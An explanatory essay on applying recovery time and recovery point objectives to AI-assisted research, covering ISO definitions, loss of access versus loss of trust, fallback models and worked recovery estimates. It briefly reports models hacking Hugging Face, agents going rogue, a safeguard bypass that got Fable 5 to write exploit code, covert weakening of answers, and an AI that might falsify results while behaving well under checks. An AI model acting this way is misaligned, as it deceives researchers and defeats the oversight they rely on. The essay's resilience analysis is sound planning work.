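# Recovery Time and Recovery Point Objectives for AI-Assisted Research

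## What recovery objectives are and why anyone would apply them to research

Business continuity planning prepares an organization to keep operating through a disruption such as a fire, a cyberattack or the collapse of a supplier. Planners set two limits for each important activity. The recovery time objective is the target time within which a disrupted activity must be running again at a stated level. The recovery point objective is the furthest back in time that a disruption may set the work, usually stated as a length of time.

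Recovery time and recovery point objectives are familiar from computer systems and services. Applying them to research that people do largely with AI is a proposal, not an established practice. In this proposal, recovery time is how long people need to resume a line of research without generative AI but with ordinary software, libraries and colleagues. Recovery point is how far back a laboratory must go to find work that it still has and can rely on.

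### How a bank sets the two limits

A bank that processes online payments, for example, needs to know what happens during an outage before it can decide how quickly to restore the system. Planners call the study of these effects a business impact analysis. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) requires one from every organization that wants to conform to ISO 22301, its standard for managing business continuity.

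A companion guide, ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), lays out a method. The bank first chooses which kinds of harm count, such as lost money, legal trouble or a damaged reputation. For each kind, it can set a threshold at which the harm becomes unacceptable, such as the suspension of its licence or a loss large enough to threaten its viability. It then estimates how much harm would have built up after an hour, six hours, a day, three days and a week. Harm rarely grows steadily, since contract penalties mount as the outage goes on, while a reputation can be lost all at once. The bank also has to assume that the failure comes at the worst possible moment, which for payments might be the last working day of the month.

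The time at which the harm first crosses a threshold is the maximum tolerable period of disruption. PECB, a certification body, gives 12 hours as an example for a bank's online payment system; beyond that, customers' losses may become critical and the regulator may step in. (The other figures for the bank are invented.)

Suppose half the usual volume of payments is enough to keep wages and rents moving. That is the bank's minimum acceptable level, the rate or quality of work at which an activity counts as resumed, though not yet back to normal. The bank might then set a recovery time objective of four hours, meaning that within four hours of any failure, the system must be handling at least half its usual volume. The remaining eight hours are a margin in case the recovery goes badly. For its records, the bank might set a recovery point objective of five minutes.

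The managers who run an activity supply most of the information behind these figures, and they have their own interests. ISO warns that some of them overstate what they need while others understate it. It therefore insists that thresholds be as objective and measurable as possible, and that top management, which can see across the whole organization, approve them.

### The ISO definitions and their order

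ISO's *Security and resilience* (November 2025), the fourth and current edition of the vocabulary standard ISO 22300, defines the maximum tolerable period of disruption as the time it would take for the adverse impacts of not providing a product or service, or not performing an activity, to become unacceptable. The recovery time objective is a prioritized time frame within that period for resuming disrupted activities "at a specified minimum acceptable capacity". A target time with no stated capacity is therefore incomplete, because "back in four hours" could mean processing one payment a minute or ten thousand.

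In the vocabulary, the minimum business continuity objective is the lowest level of products or services that the organization finds acceptable. Strictly, that term applies to what the organization delivers, and "minimum acceptable capacity" applies to the activities behind the delivery. The phrase "minimum acceptable level" can cover both with little loss of precision.

Under these definitions, the recovery time objective may not exceed the maximum tolerable period of disruption. A note in the 2025 vocabulary requires the objective to be strictly shorter, while the 2021 guide also allows the two to be equal. A bank that could tolerate 12 hours of disruption but set a 15-hour objective would be planning to recover after the harm had become unacceptable.

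The tolerable period depends on the harm, not on how quickly the bank can recover. If the bank discovers that its engineers need 20 hours, the limit is still 12 hours, and the bank needs more staff, a spare system or a simpler fallback to meet it.

ISO defines the recovery point objective as the point to which an organization restores the information and data that an activity uses, so that the activity can operate when it resumes. The objective is measured in time, not in the number of items lost. If the bank's system fails at 14:00 and the last usable copy dates from 13:56, the bank has lost four minutes of data and met its five-minute objective. Four minutes of data might include 200 payments at three in the morning or 20,000 at midday at the end of the month. The bank cannot know in advance how many payments it will lose, but it can control how often it makes a copy, and the standard notes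 that organizations typically use the objective to set that frequency. With hourly copies, the bank can lose up to an hour of data, so a five-minute objective calls for a copy at least every five minutes.

Organizations should also work out the greatest data loss they can tolerate and set the recovery point objective at or below that limit.

The two objectives are independent. A bank can restore its system in ten minutes but only with yesterday's records, or take two days and recover every payment. Planners set separate limits for downtime and data loss because the activity determines which is worse.

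### Targets and results

An objective is a target, and having one does not show that an organization can meet it. ISO 22301 distinguishes an objective, a "result to be achieved", from performance, a "measurable result". The achieved recovery time, which practitioners often call the "recovery time actual", is how long a recovery took in a real disruption or a timed exercise.

The relation is easy to write down. Let D be the moment of disruption, R the moment at which the activity is running again at its minimum acceptable level, and P the point to which its data goes back. A recovery meets its targets, and the targets themselves are sound, when both of these lines hold:

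- R − D ≤ recovery time objective ≤ maximum tolerable period of disruption
- D − P ≤ recovery point objective ≤ maximum tolerable data loss

Only D, R and P are observed. Suppose the bank simulates a failure at 14:00, and its engineers reach half the usual volume at 20:30, using records from 13:40. The achieved recovery time is six and a half hours, which misses the four-hour target but stays inside the 12-hour limit. The restored records predate the failure by 20 minutes, against a target of five. The bank learns that its recovery time target was optimistic and that its copying schedule does not work as designed, which it could not have learned from the written targets alone.

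Recovery time ends when an activity reaches its minimum acceptable level, but the backlog can keep growing after that. If the bank runs at half volume for ten hours after 20:30, another five hours' worth of payments joins the six and a half already waiting. According to ISO's guide, an activity may restart with fewer resources than usual and later need more than usual to clear the backlog. A bank's backlog lasts days, but that of a research group working at a fraction of its former speed could last much longer, and the recovery time alone would not show this.

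ISO 22301 requires organizations to hold exercises at planned intervals and whenever the organization or its surroundings change significantly, and to document the results. Exercising after significant changes is the more demanding requirement for a laboratory, because a recovery time measured before a large shift of work to AI may be of little use afterward.

### How much research AI now does

The case for applying recovery objectives to research depends on how much of the work AI already does. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full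 autonomy. AI "leads", the level just below full autonomy, when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. One level lower, it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels. None was fully autonomous, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reported.

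The shift to AI has gone further in coding. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI is taking on some of the judgement in research as well as the labour. The Next Web reported that in an internal Anthropic experiment on difficult junctures in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A group that loses its AI may therefore become less able to decide what to do next, as well as slower.

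These are Anthropic's measurements of itself, and the 26% comes from a prototype index built from internal records, including Slack messages. The index measures who does the work, but AI's share of the work doesn't show how well people would manage alone. A laboratory where AI leads a quarter of the work and the staff could take it over in a week is in a better position than one where AI leads a tenth and nobody could take it over.

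The same recovery point, measured in hours or days, now covers far more work than it did when people typed everything themselves. In August, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own) were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and its monitors analysed more than a billion of their decisions. At that rate, going back one day would put over 32 million decisions in question, and going back a week would put more than 225 million in question. Most of these decisions are surely trivial, and counting them is a poor way to measure research.

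A laboratory may lose access to its AI because of an outage, a supplier's decision or a government's order. It may also still have access but no longer trust the AI. For example, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup.

### How far the carry-over has got

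The standards do not exclude research. In ISO 22301, "business" can mean whatever activities are core to an organization's purpose, and the requirements apply to organizations of any type. The committee draft of a third edition, *Security and resilience*, keeps that broad scope. A laboratory that did an ordinary impact analysis would already have to list its AI among the resources it depends on, and might well record it as a single point of failure.

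The limits would apply to a research line, which is a continuing programme of work on one question, including its people, code, data, results and plans.

| Quantity | In the bank | In AI-assisted research |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tolerable period of disruption | 12 hours | The time after which the harm from a stopped research line becomes unacceptable |
| Minimum acceptable level | Half the usual volume of payments | The rate or quality of unaided work that counts as having resumed |
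| Recovery time objective | 4 hours | The target time for unaided people to reach that level |
| Recovery point objective | 5 minutes | The oldest trusted point to which the line may have to return |

The trusted point in the last row is the latest state of a research line whose soundness does not depend on the AI now in doubt. This extends the original idea, because the bank is missing data and can restore it from a good copy, whereas a laboratory might have every file intact and backed up and still be unable to build on any of them. The extension is smaller than it looks, since the ISO definition requires data that lets the activity operate, and results that nobody can rely on do not meet that requirement.

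Recovery time has to be adapted differently. The bank usually recovers by restarting the same system or an identical spare. The laboratory would have people take over the work, which makes its plan closer to what continuity planners call a workaround, like a shop taking cash when the card reader fails. In its guide, ISO asks managers to report the workarounds they have and to state the minimum knowledge and skills an activity needs from its staff. A shop assistant needs little practice to count change, but it is much less clear whether researchers can take over a line of research that an AI has been leading. The laboratory would have to decide separately how long it could tolerate the attempt.

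The laboratories do not yet publicly report recovery times or recovery points. The measures that Anthropic began to publish in September cover AI's share of the work, the number of agents, the monitoring of their actions and the computing power used for safety research. OpenAI's promised reports, according to The Business Times, will cover unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI. Recovery time might be measured from the start of such behaviour, but reporting the behaviour does not measure the recovery.

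The closest technical literature is on AI agents that keep memories, permissions and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on such systems, most of them from 2023 onwards. Among other things, it examines whether an operator can roll back both a stored item and the decisions that followed from it. It finds that researchers have worked much more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or recovering it, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability". Recovery is also hard to time. In one of the survey's examples, an attacker plants a false memory during an ordinary session, and it may affect the agent only much later, so the time when the problem appears is a poor guide to how far back the damage goes.

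Ding and colleagues offer a pilot test that scores the quality of an agent's answers, how its stored information changes, and whether it meets its obligations to recover. They say their corpus covers a defined scope and is not exhaustive. An agent's memory is also only one part of a research line, so a laboratory could restore that memory perfectly and still have months of results to check.

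## Losing access to an AI and losing trust in it

If a laboratory loses access to an AI, the AI's past work is as reliable as it was before, and the problem is how long the research is interrupted. If the laboratory stops trusting the AI, that past work is in doubt too, and the researchers must check months of results while they restart their research.

When a team loses trust in its AI, the same people have to resume the work and check the AI's past results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team of ten needs 60 person-days to take over a research line from its AI and another 40 to check the past results. The team would be running again six working days after losing access, but would need ten after losing trust, assuming that nobody can safely build on the results until someone has checked them.

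The two disruptions also set the work back by different amounts. In an outage, the team might lose an afternoon's unfinished session. If the team loses trust in the AI, it has to return to its trusted point, which could be months earlier.

### Four kinds of disruption

| Disruption | Recovery time at stake? | Recovery point at stake? | May the AI help with the recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | Yes | Barely; only unfinished work | Not while it is down, but it can help clear the backlog later |
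| Legal withdrawal | Yes | No, unless the reason for it also casts doubt on the work | No, but models outside the order may |
| Capability fault in one type of task | Only for that type of task | Yes, for work of that type | Yes, on other types of task |
| Suspected deliberate deception | Yes | Yes, for everything the AI worked on | No |

With a capability fault, the team knows which work to recheck. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked AI coding agents to write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake: they computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are very different when the points form a long, flat triangle. A laboratory that found this mistake in its own code could search for every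 calculation of that kind and recheck only those.

When researchers suspect an AI of deception, they have no clear boundary between the work they can trust and the work they need to recheck. The AI might have chosen which results to falsify, or behaved well wherever it expected a check, so finding no problems in a sample is weaker evidence that the rest is sound than it would be after an honest mistake. Asking the AI to list its own doubtful work would let it influence what people examine.

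When a laboratory stops trusting an AI, it usually switches the AI off and so loses access as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Mathematicians can check that disproof without trusting the model, but months of experiments and code from the same model would be much harder to verify.

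A team may also have a fault for weeks without knowing what kind it is. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the trouble to three unrelated product changes that affected different users at different times. Neither the underlying model nor the interface through which other software calls it had changed. Groups that called the model directly therefore had nothing to recheck, but those that used Claude Code might have had weeks of work to review. According to The Decoder, one of the changes, an instruction to keep answers short, lasted from April 16 to April 20 and reduced quality by 3% on a later test. The Decoder adds that the combined decline was at first hard to tell from normal variation.

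### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The first problem was a loss of trust. Fable 5's safety documentation disclosed that the model would, without telling users, give weaker answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologized and decided to make the limit visible. Few requests were affected, but they were for the kind of work an AI laboratory does. A group that had used Fable 5 for such work would have had reason to recheck that work, even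 though the model was still running.

Customers lost access next. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States. The bar included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available.

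The letter did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, older and less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. The dispute was about how attackers could use the model and gave customers no reason to doubt the work Fable 5 had already done for them, so their recovery points were unaffected.

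On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that these were more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

Fable 5 was therefore gone for about 19 days, which is the achieved recovery time of Anthropic's service. A customer's own recovery time could have been far shorter, since it ended when the customer's work was running acceptably on something else. For many, that would have been Opus 4.8. An Anthropic executive had told Fortune that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other leading models, so switching meant using a weaker model, but it returned customers to roughly what they had been using the week before. Fable 5 had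 also been available for only three days, which left very little time to build a research line around it.

The episode tested how well customers could switch models, not whether they could work without them. A laboratory that got through it easily has therefore learned almost nothing about its recovery time without generative AI.

Even switching models takes some care. The National Law Review warned that companies might have to repeat their validation procedures and check their commitments to customers before moving work to a substitute. It also suggested checking for software that would keep sending requests to the suspended models, and recording when access ended and which model replaced it. A laboratory could also use that record to identify which work to doubt if the substitute later turns out to be faulty. An article in Solicitors Journal (2026) advised lawyers to treat such shutdowns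 as a continuity problem first and a contract problem second, and to ask clients whether they had a realistic fallback.

When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. A group that did a lot of debugging could have regained access to Fable 5 and still worked more slowly than before.

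### Three fallbacks

A laboratory that loses its main AI can fall back on an earlier version from the same developer, a model from another developer, or people working without AI.

When the problem is only access, switching to an earlier version is usually quickest, because the team's tools and contracts largely carry over. But an earlier version doesn't help if the developer's whole service fails. A model from another developer would still be available then, although one government can restrict several developers at once. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, in the same weeks of June 2026, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Working without AI avoids dependence on any developer, but it is likely to be the slowest option.

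When a laboratory loses trust in an AI, how quickly it can switch to a fallback matters less than whether the fallback has the same fault. An earlier version of the AI is the weakest choice because it probably learned from much of the same data by similar methods, and it may already have had the fault without anyone looking for it. The laboratory would need evidence that the fault arose after the earlier version was finished.

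*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Two closely related models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

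Models from different companies were less alike on average, but the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even across companies. These models are now old, but if the pattern has held, laboratories that always switch to the best available alternative will tend to choose one that shares many of their first model's errors.

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another's work. Suppose 100 of the doubted AI's answers are wrong, and the replacement gets 30 of those questions wrong too. If the two agree on 60% of their joint mistakes, 18 wrong answers pass the check. With random mistakes, only ten would pass. (The 30 is invented; the 60% comes from Kim and colleagues.)

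### How much another developer's model helps

Studies of code give a better idea of how much a change of developer helps. They draw on an old method for making software reliable, in which several teams write the same program and the programs vote on each output. Voting works best if the programs fail independently. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independence predicts F₁ × F₂ / T shared failures, or about one if each program fails ten tests out of a hundred.

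Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, applied this test to twelve models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models shared far more failures than they would have if they failed independently. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%.

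Ron and colleagues found much the same with 48 programs from five coding tools, most of which ran models from a single developer. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs. A team that changed tools would therefore often have met the same fault again. But every program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial screening had no failures, so a team that switched to Codex would have avoided the fault. The study used a single programming task, and another task might have favoured a different tool.

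A laboratory can't tell from company names which replacement model will work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that developers train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring how often two models fail together, and again whenever either one changes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues that counting providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is.

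These studies measured ordinary mistakes, so it is less clear how far deliberate misbehaviour is shared. Two leading developers did have similar trouble in the same summer. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, and its largest planned training runs stayed on hold after that, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. A laboratory that left one developer over such behaviour could not have assumed that the other was free of it.

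Models might also pass traits to each other through training data. In experiments published in 2025, a model told to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a training shortcut that adjusts a small add-on to the model, and disappeared when the whole model was retrained. Shared training data and methods are probably a bigger concern for a laboratory.

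### What unaided people leave exposed

People also make shared mistakes, because some parts of a problem are hard or badly specified for everyone. In a 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated with AI, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the interceptor program without communicating, and their failures coincided far more often than expected by chance.

People seem to differ from one another more than AI models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from different companies forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Several people checking a result separately should therefore catch more errors than several models would, although the three models tested are now well out of date.

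People who have worked with an AI for years may also have absorbed its assumptions. Spiro looked for this in public forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared, and found no clear influence. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so this result is weak reassurance.

The exposure that is hardest to remove comes from material that people inherit. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes three different models that all read the same corrupted stream of measurements. Their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single opinion, because one fault can mislead them all. Three careful researchers would have the same problem. If the doubted AI wrote the script that cleaned a laboratory's data, everyone who uses the cleaned data inherits the script's errors, whichever fallback the laboratory chose.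 The researchers would have to check the script themselves or return to the raw data.

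## Recovery time for a research line

When a laboratory falls back on people working without AI, the recovery time of a research line is the time from the disruption until those people are doing the work at the minimum acceptable level. The laboratory can quantify this time only after defining which event marks the start, who counts as working without AI, and what level of work counts as resumed.

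In an outage or a legal withdrawal, recovery time starts when the AI stops working. The start is less obvious after a loss of trust, because the fault may have begun months before anyone noticed, and managers may take days to act once they hear of it. It is probably most useful to count from when someone with the authority to stop using the AI learns of a credible reason to do so. Counting from when the fault began would include time that belongs to the recovery point, because the period before anyone noticed determines how much work is in doubt. If recovery time started at the decision to stop, a laboratory that hesitated for a month would look as quick as one that acted the same day.

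Some cases are borderline when a laboratory rules out generative AI but allows ordinary software and help from colleagues. Some code editors suggest whole functions, search engines summarize pages, and a colleague on another team may still be using the AI and passing on its answers. The laboratory has to list what it allows and decide whether that includes programs the AI wrote earlier. The team can keep running those programs if it has only lost access to the AI, but would have to check them if it no longer trusts the AI.

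The simplest way to set the minimum acceptable level is as a fraction of the team's output with AI. The team should hold that level for a week or two before the work counts as resumed, so that one good day is not mistaken for recovery.

### The stages of a recovery

The first stage, deciding to withdraw the AI, takes almost no time in an outage. When the problem is whether the AI can be trusted, someone has to weigh uncertain evidence against what would be lost by stopping, and it helps if the laboratory has already decided who that person is.

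The team then reads through the work to find out what the AI was doing, which results are finished, what it tried and abandoned, and why it chose its current approach. The team completes little or no research during this time.

Next they rebuild the tools that relied on the AI. A laboratory might have a system that calls a model to label data, sort experimental results or write the code for each new run. Without the AI, those steps stop until people replace them with ordinary scripts or do them by hand.

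Finally, the team regains speed. People work slowly at first because the tasks are unfamiliar and some of their skills have gone unused, but they improve with practice.

Some of this work can overlap, but people can't replace a tool until they know what it did. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, partly overlapped development and production engineering when it refurbished the B61 bomb. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, this overlap left little time to make critical materials or evaluate test results before full production.

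### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A team working with AI produces one unit of research per working day. Its speed-up factor is 4, so without AI the same people could in practice produce at most 0.25 units a day. The laboratory's minimum acceptable output is 0.20 units a day.

A credible report of a fault arrives, and the team stops using the AI while managers consider it. Deciding takes 3 working days, reading in takes 15 and rebuilding the tools takes 10. The team produces nothing during those 28 days. After that, its daily output follows this curve, where t is the number of working days since it finished rebuilding:

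output = 0.25 − 0.15 × e^(−t/20)

The team restarts at 0.10 units a day, 0.15 below its ceiling. That gap halves about every 14 working days. Output reaches 0.20 when the gap has shrunk to 0.05, a third of its original size, which takes 20 × ln 3, or about 22 working days. The whole recovery therefore takes 50 working days, or ten weeks.

Changing any part of the definition changes the answer:

| Definition used | Recovery time in working days |
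|---|---|
| Clock starts at the first credible report, no generative AI, level of 0.20 | 50 |
| Clock starts when managers decide | 47 |
| Clock starts when the fault began, 30 working days before the report | 80 |
| Team may use a weaker AI that makes it 1.5 times as fast as unaided work | 37 |
| Level of 0.15 | 36 |
| Level of 0.24 | 82 |
| Level of 0.30 | Never |

(The row for the weaker AI assumes that the team still restarts at 0.10 and that the gap to its new ceiling, 0.375, closes at the same rate.)

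At a level of 0.30 the team never recovers, however long it practises, because it is trying to exceed its ceiling. Levels just below the ceiling are reachable but slow: raising the requirement from 0.20 to 0.24 adds more than six weeks. In general, with c for the ceiling, s for the output at restart, m for the minimum acceptable level and k for the time constant (20 days here), the last stage takes:

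t = k × ln((c − s) / (c − m))

The formula has an answer only when the target m is below the ceiling c. Since the ceiling is one divided by the speed-up factor, a laboratory can check whether its target is possible before estimating anything else. The team in the example would recover in 39 days with a speed-up factor of 3. With a factor of 5, its ceiling would be exactly 0.20, so it would approach its target without ever reaching it. Researchers' estimates of the speed-up factor differ by more than the gap between 3 and 5, so a single recovery time is likely to look more precise than it is.

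A laboratory that needs 0.30 but calculates that it would never reach it should arrange for more people rather than lower the target. If output rose in proportion to staff, a team 50% larger would have a ceiling of 0.375, although the new members would also have to familiarize themselves with the research.

### The backlog

In the worked example, the team would have produced 50 units of work by day 50 under the old plan. It has produced about 3.5, so it is about 46.5 units behind even though it has recovered by its own definition.

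Even at its ceiling, the team produces only 0.25 of the one unit planned per day, so the backlog grows by 0.75 units every working day. The backlog is about 85 units by day 100 and almost 198 by day 250, roughly a working year after the disruption.

If the AI came back on day 50, the backlog would stop growing but would shrink only if the team worked faster than the old plan required. At 1.2 units a day, clearing 46.5 units would take about 232 working days, or most of a year. Alternatively, if the laboratory cut the plan to 0.20 units a day from the date of the disruption, the unaided team would catch up on day 200.

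NNSA's refurbishment of the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, was delayed by a year. GAO reported that NNSA then raised its planned yearly production so that it could still finish on the original date. The faster schedule needed more resources and left less room for error. NNSA's production officials said they might miss the new schedule if they did not get those resources or ran into any production problem, and they considered both to be realistic possibilities.

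The delay also cost money at the Pantex plant in Texas, which had no problems of its own but was waiting to assemble the warheads. Pantex spent $24 million in fiscal year 2008 to stay ready, including keeping its technicians' skills up. A stalled research line could hold up other teams in the same way, and neither its recovery time nor its own backlog would measure the effect on those teams.

### Why a program's files may not be enough

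The 15 days for reading in will be enough only if the files contain what people need to know. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) gives a reason to doubt that they do. He argues that programmers mainly build their own understanding of how a program deals with a problem, and that the program text and documentation are secondary.

He calls this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. People who have a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why they wrote it that way. They can also see how best to change the program to do something new.

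Naur thinks documentation can't fully capture what a programmer needs to know to change a program well. The programmer has to recognize how a new demand resembles what the program already does. In his view, people can't reduce such resemblances to rules, just as they can't write down rules for recognizing a face or a tune.

His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a good one, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group had the full program text, extensive design notes and the first group's advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, although the existing design already had facilities for what the group wanted and the documentation discussed them at length. Members of the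 first group saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without that help. After about ten years, its original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made that structure useless.

Naur argues that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may still run and produce useful results, so people may not notice until they need to change it. Similarly, if people can rerun the AI's experiments, a research line's output might reach the minimum acceptable level even though nobody could adapt the work to a surprising result. That level should therefore include a test of understanding, such as redesigning an experiment to check an explanation that the notes do not consider.

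Naur concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He expects that teams will rarely have to try, since a new team would almost always know something of the old team's thinking, but he considers revival costly even with that knowledge. He would usually discard the old program text and let the new team solve the problem from the beginning, which he thinks would cost no more and might cost less.

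A laboratory has the same choice. In the worked example, starting again would be quicker if the team could reach 0.20 units a day in less than 50 working days without reading the AI's work. After a loss of trust, starting again also spares people from building on results they would have to check.

Naur's cases show that good documentation can fail to convey a design, but they are thin evidence for his stronger conclusion that it always must. They come from his own experience and from people directly involved, and they concern programs that people wrote. The second group did finish its compiler.

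### Tacit knowledge in weapons design

Similar evidence comes from nuclear weapons, where governments have spent heavily on both secrecy and documentation. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put fully into words, and perhaps cannot. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example. If designers stopped working and no new generation learned from them, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and making them again would be more like inventing them than copying them.

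MacKenzie's book version of the argument, in *Knowing Machines*, draws partly on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers said that a newcomer with a relevant physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found that he could not.

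The attempts to copy the first American bombs are more telling, because the copiers had unusually good information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who spied for the Soviet Union, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team still took four years to build its version, slightly longer than the original American project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, recalled that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

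Britain had documents and more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of its wartime mission. They helped to write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the laboratory's work. The British bomb still took five years. The mission's members knew the components and the principle well, but none of them knew, for instance, how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it.

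MacKenzie acknowledges that these histories do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Britain devoted fewer resources to the work than the United States had. Some of the designers who stressed personal judgement may have wanted to protect nuclear testing from a ban. Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less for the hydrogen bomb, since three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had.

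The copiers succeeded, which counts against Naur's "strictly impossible", but a full description saved them much less time than they had hoped, so estimates of reading-in time may be too low. If the research line in the worked example represents 60 days of work with AI, and the speed-up factor is 4, the same people would need 240 days to redo it unaided. An estimate of 15 days for reading in and 10 for rebuilding therefore assumes that the records save them about 90% of that effort.

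### Remaking Fogbank

Official accounts disagree about how much anyone forgot about making Fogbank, the material behind the W76 delay. They describe a more complicated case than the common story that the government forgot how to make it.

Fogbank's composition and purpose are classified. NNSA's predecessors made it at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee in the 1980s, then closed the production line and dismantled most of it in the 1990s. In 2000 NNSA needed more Fogbank for the W76, and identified the material as one of the programme's biggest risks because, according to GAO, the agency had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

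NNSA planned for the problem. It would build a new plant early enough to allow two years of relearning, practise in a small pilot plant that had survived, and develop a substitute material. It carried out none of these properly:

- The new plant was due to start in March 2005 and started about a year late. Its construction schedule was unrealistic, and NNSA and the contractor disagreed about safety rules. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction and could not settle the dispute.
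- The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003 and then lost its funding to other weapons programmes. NNSA paid for more work there in 2004, but less than it had originally planned.
- NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

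In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. A crash programme failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The overrun came to $69 million: $22 million for Fogbank's production problems, $23 million for the substitute NNSA had revived, and $24 million for the delay at Pantex.

NNSA disputed part of this account, saying it had neither lost the recipe nor forgotten how to make the material (statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). NNSA attributed the trouble to starting a complex process from scratch, and said the loss of experienced staff had made this harder. In a separate commentary, the Center read the audit as evidence of bad management, not of missing technical expertise.

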